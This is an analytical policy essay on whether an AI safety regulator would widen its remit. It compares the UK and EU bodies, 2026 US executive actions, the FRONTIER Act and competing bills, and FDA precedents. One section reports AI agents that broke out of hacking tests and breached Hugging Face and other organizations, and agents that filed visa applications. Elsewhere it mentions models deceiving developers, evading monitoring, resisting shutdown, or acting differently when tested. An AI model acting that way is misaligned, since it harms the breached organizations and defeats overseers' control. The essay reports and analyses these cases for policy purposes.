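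Britain's institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is part of the science and technology department and needs companies' consent to test their models.

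Politicians made both of these changes. Neither institute had failed publicly, so the reputation account does little to explain the changes. New governments with different priorities are a better explanation.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up within its technology department in early 2024 and planned to give it more than 140 staff. The office enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, which the EU adopted that year. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a near miss would not normally count.

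The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

Legislators also gave the Commission some room to widen its own remit. It can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In November 2025 it proposed that the AI Office also supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission said this would make oversight less fragmented, though it would take work away from national regulators. The proposal is good evidence that the Commission sought a new duty, and a record of successful enforcement can't explain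 why, because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

### The June order and the suspension of Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Officials would decide which models qualified by using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

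That same month, the White House imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, in response to Anthropic's decision to expand access to them and another company's report of a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States (Londoño 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*). Anthropic said this was so complicated to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

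The administration therefore relied on a power over exports, not over AI safety. This resembled a jurisdictional claim, because the administration applied an existing power in a way that, according to Londoño, the industry had no reason to expect. But the White House made the claim, and CAISI had no comparable power. Carpenter's theory is about agencies that earn deference from politicians, whereas here politicians acted directly.

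Londoño works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and considers the voluntary scheme a disguised licensing system. He argues that companies that don't submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. But he also reports Anthropic's claim that it tested the model with government officials and was assured that the model was safe. If that is true, cooperating did not protect the company, which doesn't fit well with his argument.

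His complaint about procedure is stronger. He writes that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, and that nobody outside knew what would make the models safe enough to return. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Outsiders therefore had reason to wonder whether officials were judging the models or the company.

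### AI agents that reached outside systems

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions with little human supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

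Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026).

These incidents were near misses for the public, given the harm they could have done, although the organizations that the agents entered did suffer breaches. No American agency had a clear duty to prevent the incidents, so they were not visible failures by a regulator. CAISI could have blamed a lack of legal power and asked for more, as the FDA did in 1937. But most of the people who publicly argued that the government needed more power were legislators and White House appointees.

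### The FTC, the Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, started investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), so the disclosure can't have prompted it, although it probably made it more urgent.

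Of the American responses, this looks most like an existing agency extending its own work to AI. But it is hard to tell how far the FTC acted on its own initiative, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was a Trump appointee who soon joined the president's task force.

Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, a few days after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, heads the Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and besides Ferguson its members include senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the members Fortune names comes from the Commerce Department,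 which runs CAISI.

The Force coordinates policy and has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Two weeks after his appointment, Clayton said Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reports that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports, and that Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why they were needed. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organizations concerned fix their systems.

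Clayton came closer than any other American official to publicly seeking new authority over AI companies. But the power he was asking for would belong to the government as a whole, and the president had created the Force and set its task. If Congress or the president later makes reporting compulsory, it will still matter which body receives the reports, because that body will learn the most about what goes wrong.

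The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November, under senior officials Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign governments, international criminal organizations and people or companies engaged in fraud. The task force therefore focuses more on outsiders who might compromise or misuse American AI than on companies that lose control of their own agents. Attorney General Todd Blanche presented it as a partner of Clayton's Force.

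Maor's point that a regulator may claim authority when a rival moves first explains little here. The same president had chosen the leaders of all these bodies, and the Justice Department followed the Force without challenging it. CAISI had no legal authority to defend against any of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had begun work on a federal AI law before the incidents became public. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. FedScoop reports that the draft would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for the center through 2029. The center would have evaluated AI systems and written voluntary guidelines.

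The draft covered so many subjects that it could have gone to up to eight House committees, so its authors split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The provisions on CAISI's future went to the House Science Committee (2026), whose text would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. The rules for frontier developers went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two other members from each party.

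The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the regulator a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The bill never mentions CAISI, so the institute, which has experience testing frontier models, would have no guaranteed part in regulating them, though the secretary could ask for its help. This separation of testing from regulation may have more to do with committee jurisdictions than with anyone's opinion of CAISI's work.

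The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties fall on companies that over three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a private organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether, with its safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control.

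A developer could release a model without waiting for the Under Secretary's permission, so this is not approval regulation. The standard is also less strict than the one that caused the FDA difficulty over cigarettes, because a regulator could leave a frontier model on the market without calling it safe.

The bill restricts one way of widening the regulator's remit. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, which would drop companies from the remit, but lowering them to add smaller companies would take an act of Congress. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the EU's Commission could respond by changing its threshold, but the American regulator could not.

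The Under Secretary would have much more room to demand more of companies already covered. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and review the plans at least once a year, and could order an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded mostly by demanding more of companies it already regulated.

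A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), catastrophic harm, and loss of control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring would also count if this materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

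The bill has no separate category for near misses, but loss of control counts even when nobody gets hurt. An agent's escape from a test into another company's computers would probably count, though the bill does not define loss of control. If the developer stopped the agent just before it escaped, the incident might not count. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

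### Who could stop a model under the Act

The Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would have the power to stop a model. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. In Carpenter's terms, the expert regulator would have little autonomy over the most important decision in the Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lays out the procedure in steps.

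1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, that lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.
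4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. Courts could not review a provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds.

Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the White House would have had trouble using export controls for that purpose. But an administration could still use them if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology away from a foreign government.

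### Competing bills

Other proposals would choose a different regulator, ask for different reports or put a judge in charge of stopping a model.

| Proposal | Regulator | What companies or evaluators would report | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Stolen weights, loss of control, some deception and catastrophic harm, within 72 hours | The Commerce Secretary could order it |
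| Anthropic's draft (October) | Commerce Department | An evaluator's finding of imminent risk, within 72 hours | Commerce could ask a federal judge to order it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June) | Commerce Department | Dangerous capabilities and incidents, within 7 days | None announced |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Department of Homeland Security | Incidents outside structured testing, within 15 days | The department could order a slowdown or shutdown |
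| American AI Security Act (November) | Commerce Department, with the National Security Agency reviewing models | The model itself and information about its training and safety tests, before release | Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations |

The AI Incident Reporting Act would do most to collect near misses. Its sponsor, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants companies to report models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, whether or not they succeed. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. A separate Republican bill would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including ones involving AI. The board would have no power to regulate, according to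 ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, so companies might be more candid with it.

Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

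Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October. It defines a dangerous model using the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with Commerce, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. CNA reports that the draft would prohibit any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model.

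These terms would have protected Anthropic in June, because the government could stop a model only after persuading a judge. The draft therefore gives the capture account some support, especially since it would also override certain state laws. But Anthropic was proposing binding duties for itself that federal law did not impose. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

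The American AI Security Act comes closest to approval regulation. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

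If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas a company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, even if the FDA is late. An understaffed agency would therefore have much less control over AI models than the FDA has over drugs.

### Trahan's revisions and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A similar provision in the June draft drew immediate opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the provision would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, and that his group ran advertisements against such a ban in Trahan's home state.

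On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. A week after the summary, she had not published the bill's text, so its exact triggers and any changes to the emergency powers were unclear.

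The same month, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Beyer and Moran also became co-chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety, whose members plan to investigate the causes of AI incidents and help write bills.

Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Congress may give AI regulation to several agencies partly because several committees want to oversee it.

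By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. Lieu wanted a vote on his before the session ended on 3 January 2027, when all unpassed bills would expire and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

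## Whether an AI safety regulator would widen its remit

The main bills before Congress in 2026 would give an AI regulator limited powers. Many people who expect these powers to grow are thinking of the FDA. Their reasoning explains why officials would feel pressure to expand the regulator's powers, but not who would let them.

### Why a regulator might expand

Henry Miller argued that FDA officials have more to fear from approving a harmful product than from being too cautious, and the same could be true of AI regulators. If they approve a model that later helps someone attack a hospital's computers, reporters will ask who approved it, but nobody will learn about an attack they prevented by blocking the model.

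This asymmetry is probably weaker for AI than for drugs. Patients may never hear of a delayed drug that would have helped them, but a developer waiting to sell a new model would complain loudly. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the delay could slow progress across the economy.

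The limits of the regulated product are also unclear. A drug is a particular molecule, and a company that changes the molecule has made a different drug. Companies can change an AI model after its release by fine-tuning it (training it further) or by adding software that lets it use tools. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that either change can make the model more dangerous, and that it is hard to say when the result becomes a new model that needs its own approval.

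A near miss sometimes reveals a gap in the rules, but it can seem to do so even when it shows that a safeguard worked, as the containment building did at Three Mile Island. The government's own testers may even be at fault, and their failure is a poor argument for giving them more to do. In summer 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a serious failure to contain AI agents, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to LawAI (2026).

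Once officials start looking for gaps, they can come to see neighbouring activities as part of the risk. An abandoned drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, for some later changes to a model, or for operating a large data centre. After thalidomide, the FDA similarly began supervising drug trials as well as judging finished applications.

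The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says that China turned a registration process for AI products into a licensing regime, and warns that Washington could quickly do something similar. But China's government wanted that control for itself, so the example is weak evidence of whether a regulator would expand to protect its reputation.

### One near miss and four responses

Suppose Congress creates a regulator whose approval companies need before releasing the largest AI models. The regulator approves one, and six months later a small software company fine-tunes the model to control chemical dosing at a city's waterworks. A sensor fails, and the model starts adding far too much chlorine. An engineer shuts it off after four minutes, before the water reaches anyone. The next day, newspapers report in their headlines that federal officials had approved the model.

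The regulator could respond with stricter tests, requiring developers to show how their models behave when a sensor gives false readings. It could probably do this quickly under its existing powers, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after Three Mile Island. But if the fine-tuning caused the error, testing the original model might not have revealed it.

If officials think the fine-tuning was to blame, they have a good case for a wider remit. They can say the law let them examine the developer but not the company that changed the model, just as the FDA could say in 1937 that it had no power to require safety tests. Congress might agree, but the regulator could then go from overseeing half a dozen developers to thousands of software companies. The FDA's experience with millions of e-cigarette applications should make officials cautious about asking for this.

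The regulator could blame the developer more convincingly if the developer had found the problem in its own tests and hidden the results. The regulator could then fine the company and keep the same remit. Without evidence of concealment, critics would ask why officials had trusted the developer.

Officials could also decline a wider role, saying that they assess models, not waterworks, and that approval never meant a model was safe for every use. This would spare them a job they might do badly. It could also make it harder to claim authority later, because courts may cite an agency's earlier statements that it lacked authority, as the Supreme Court did when the FDA tried to regulate tobacco.

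The choice would depend on which audience mattered most to officials and what they could have known when they approved the model. A wider remit is most likely if the danger arose from an activity that officials could not see and that legislators already wanted someone to oversee. If officials had seen the warning signs and ignored them, a request for more power would be much harder to defend, although the SEC gained more power after the Madoff fraud.

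### Where drug-style approval fits AI poorly

According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval regulation is workable for drugs because officials can identify the product and the company, know most of the harms to look for, and can see whether the company is running the required trials. The number of companies is also manageable, and doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary use. Frontier AI does not yet meet several of these conditions.

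The table lists four of the problems that Carpenter and Ezell discuss. The last column is an inference about what a regulator might want in response, not their recommendations.

| Problem with AI | Why drugs are easier | Power a regulator might want |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can change a model after approval | The molecule stays the same | Approval of major changes |
| The company using a model may set its own safeguards | Licensed doctors prescribe approved drugs | Rules for companies that use models |
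| Tests may miss harms nobody has imagined | Researchers know to check for common harms, such as liver damage | Monitoring after release |
| A developer could train a model in secret | Companies must register drugs before testing them on people | Reports from data centres on large training runs |

The poor fit could therefore encourage a regulator to expand, because each weakness in the approval process gives officials a reason to look beyond it. It could also make the regulator fail. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established signs of catastrophic risk.

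Even good testers may overlook an important danger. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model might learn to behave well in tests and differently in real use.

Enforcement also takes far more people than any AI body has. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*. Established regulators struggle with enforcement too. Companies promised the FDA 85 follow-up studies of drugs it approved in 2008, but had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments five years later.

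Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They think lighter rules, such as mandatory reporting, could teach officials how to do it. The FDA started with no veto over most medicines. But Carpenter and Ezell find no evidence that regulation always moves in one direction, and note that many industries have been deregulated.

### The dispute over an FDA for AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gathered experts on drugs and AI to discuss whether the United States needed an FDA for AI. Many participants thought it did not, at least not in that exact form. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on creating a new agency, but argues that politicians should learn from how the FDA works.

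The institute's main lesson is that requiring approval before sale makes companies prove their claims. Large technology companies can treat a fine as an ordinary cost, but they could not ignore a regulator that controlled whether they could sell a product. Requiring approval also produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out.

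The AI Now Institute also wants companies to show that an AI system works, not just that it is safe. This is sensible for a program that screens job applicants, because an official can check whether it does what its maker claims. Checking is much harder for a general-purpose model, whose maker may claim little that anyone can test. The institute therefore thinks the FDA's approach fits particular applications better than the models underneath them. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system.

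In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against creating an AI agency. Their main objection is that AI has uses in every industry, so an agency responsible for all of them would be an "economy-wide regulator". The agencies that oversee cars, medicine and consumer products already know more about the risks in their own fields. Thierer and Chilson also worry that many formal reviews would be out of date before officials finished them, because developers update their systems weekly or even daily.

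A regulator that oversaw only a few frontier developers would largely avoid the first objection, but only while its remit stayed narrow. Capture by industry is a more immediate danger. Thierer and Chilson argue that an agency and the companies it oversees both dislike disruption, so established developers could help write rules that burden their rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told senators that year that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale. A regulator that later extended its rules to small companies might be doing so to serve the large ones rather than to protect its reputation for vigilance.

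The Cato Institute's Londoño also opposes FDA-style approval, which he expects to bring capture, political favouritism and uncertainty. But he thinks the White House's informal vetting in 2026 was worse, because approval under a statute would at least require officials to publish reasons that companies could challenge. He also expects an established process to make outcomes somewhat more predictable. His comparison is fair, but an established process does not guarantee predictability. The FDA had one when it refused to consider Moderna's flu vaccine and then changed its mind within days.

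### What would hold a regulator back

A regulator that depends on developers for access to their models has good reason not to upset them. It would also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, because they can earn much more in industry. The AI Now Institute points out that officials might have to run their tests on computers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell AI products themselves.

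This dependence limits a voluntary body such as CAISI much more than it would limit a regulator with a veto. A developer that needs approval for its next model has to stay on good terms with officials, who could then ask for more information, or for tests the law does not mention, without widening their formal remit. The FDA gained much of its influence over drug companies this way.

Other agencies would resist some kinds of expansion. In June 2026 the White House put the Treasury in charge of coordinating the discovery and repair of software flaws, a job that, according to Lawfare, might more naturally have gone to the government's cybersecurity agency or to CAISI's parent body. Agencies can also disagree about a particular company. The National Security Agency was installing Anthropic's model while the Pentagon was removing it, according to Liccardo's *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs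 a referee* (2026).

Rival agencies are likely to affect where an AI regulator expands as well as how far. Agencies already regulate medical devices, banks and cars, and they would probably fight a newcomer that tried to control AI in those industries. No established regulator approves training runs, so the new regulator would meet less resistance there. It might therefore expand its control over how models are developed instead of how they are used in particular industries. Carpenter and Ezell find serious problems with requiring approval during development, and AI Now thinks approval works best for particular uses.

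Hostile politicians can stop a regulator more directly, by cutting its budget or replacing its leaders. They can also be unpredictable. Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, complained in May 2026 that the administration had proposed punishing states that regulated AI safety, then suggested federal vetting and quickly backed away from it.

But politicians who dislike regulators may still want power over AI. The government's role has grown without any agency earning a reputation first. The executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but Just Security noted that it also set up the kind of government test that mandatory licensing would need. The White House then restricted Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, on the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), on the right, both concluded that the voluntary scheme had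 become licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* added that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

Courts would be more likely to block a regulator from claiming new jurisdiction than from making its tests stricter. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in *Loper Bright*, and it held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. Rules that make developers publish information could also raise free-speech objections. The AI Now Institute recommends that Congress expressly empower any new agency to interpret unclear parts of its statute. This would help a regulator keep up with the technology, but it would also remove one of the main legal limits on its growth.

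Industry complaints could also slow expansion. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often build new models in months. Legislators would probably listen to such complaints if reviews of AI models took nearly that long. But large developers might complain less about rules that hurt their smaller competitors more than them.

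Fear of failure may be the most important restraint on a regulator deciding whether to take on a duty. An official who approves a general-purpose model may be blamed for anything people do with it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* notes that developers cannot eliminate false answers even from their own models, and doubts that a government could certify one as safe. Chilson, quoted by Encode, thinks approval would give people "a false sense of security". FDA officials had similar worries about cigarettes and avoided regulating them for decades.

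The same fear can have the opposite effect once officials have the duty, because they can no longer avoid blame by staying out. They then have reason to seek whatever powers would help them prevent the next failure. Because of this, and because stricter tests rarely need anyone else's consent, an AI regulator with a veto would probably demand more of the companies it already covered before it tried to cover others. A body without a veto would be more likely to stay small.

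### Reputation and democratic control

If a regulator did expand, a good reputation could make it harder for elected politicians to control. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) argues that legislators usually investigate an agency when voters or interest groups complain. Voters and groups who admire the agency complain less, and a legislator who attacks it may lose their support. Politicians therefore have less reason to check an agency as its reputation makes it more powerful.

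An agency's reputation may also be undeserved. Britain's Financial Services Authority was an international model until the 2008 financial crisis exposed its failures. Bertelli and Busuioc also cite research by Susan Moffitt on the outside experts the FDA consults in public. The FDA consults them about its riskiest drugs, which are more likely to have safety problems later, yet Congress is less likely to hold a hostile hearing over a drug if the FDA has consulted them about it. Consultation may shield the agency from blame, or the experts may have already answered Congress's questions in public.

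Bertelli and Busuioc also worry that officials can change what a law does after it passes. Legislators give an agency a job on certain terms, and the agency then builds a new group of supporters who want something different. Later politicians may go along with those supporters, even though voters never chose the change.

Bertelli and Busuioc discuss several replies from defenders of strong agencies. Defenders argue that skilled officials often make better policy than politicians would, and that needing the respect of many groups limits how far officials can abuse their power. They add that politicians who change their minds may have been persuaded rather than overruled, and that elections also represent people imperfectly, partly because richer citizens have more influence. Bertelli and Busuioc accept much of this, but answer that a varied group of supporters may still not represent the public.

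Bertelli and Busuioc's answer seems especially relevant to AI, because a regulator's closest audiences would probably be developers, security officials and safety researchers, and most voters could not judge whether its tests were any good. But the Financial Services Authority's reputation did not save it once people saw how badly it had failed, so reputation may delay political control more than it prevents it. Bertelli and Busuioc also expected populist politicians to have little respect for established authority. The Trump administration's treatment of the FDA suggests they were right, and that too much political control is currently a bigger risk for American regulators than too little.

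### Remedies and what they cost

Legislators could list the dangers that allow a regulator to act. A narrow list would stop officials from treating every alarming incident as their responsibility, and companies would know what to expect. But the list might leave out a danger nobody had foreseen. Companies could also design products to fall outside it, as some e-cigarette companies did by switching to synthetic nicotine. Congress can close such a gap, but only if it acts in time.

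Requiring a judge's approval before the government stops a model would make political retaliation harder. It would also take time, and a judge might struggle to assess technical or classified evidence. A short emergency order followed by a hearing would reduce the delay. But court approval would do little to prevent a regulator from demanding more tests, because companies seeking its goodwill might comply without going to court.

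If a regulator's powers expired unless legislators voted to keep them, officials would have to justify old rules after the original alarm had faded. However, legislators can easily add new powers to a bill that must pass. Congress strengthened the FDA in 2007 partly through the bill that renewed its user fees. Companies could also threaten to block a renewal to win concessions. An expiry date might therefore help an ambitious regulator expand or weaken a good one.

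A regulator that investigates its own part in a near miss has an obvious reason to blame a lack of power. An independent board could find instead that the regulator had ignored a warning. The board would need access to developers' records and would compete with the regulator for scarce experts. It might also recommend a wider remit for the regulator, but legislators would have better reason to believe the board than a regulator making its own case.

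Published error rates could expose an undeserved reputation, though probably slowly. Suppose a regulator approves 30 models a year, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm. The regulator would have a perfect record in about 55 percent of years. If each model had a 6 percent chance instead, it would still have a perfect record in about 16 percent of years. Officials also cannot know what a blocked model would have done. They could learn more by having a second team review some of the same models without knowing the first team's decisions, but this would cost money and take more of the developers' time.

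Officials would take a greater risk by waiting if delays were reviewed as well as harms. A yearly report could show how long each review took, why, and who had needed the model. The report might exaggerate the case for speed, because developers could put a price on their lost sales, but nobody can easily do so for an attack that never happened. Legislators should also be careful about turning the reported review times into a strict deadline. Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later, and an understaffed AI regulator could have the same problem.
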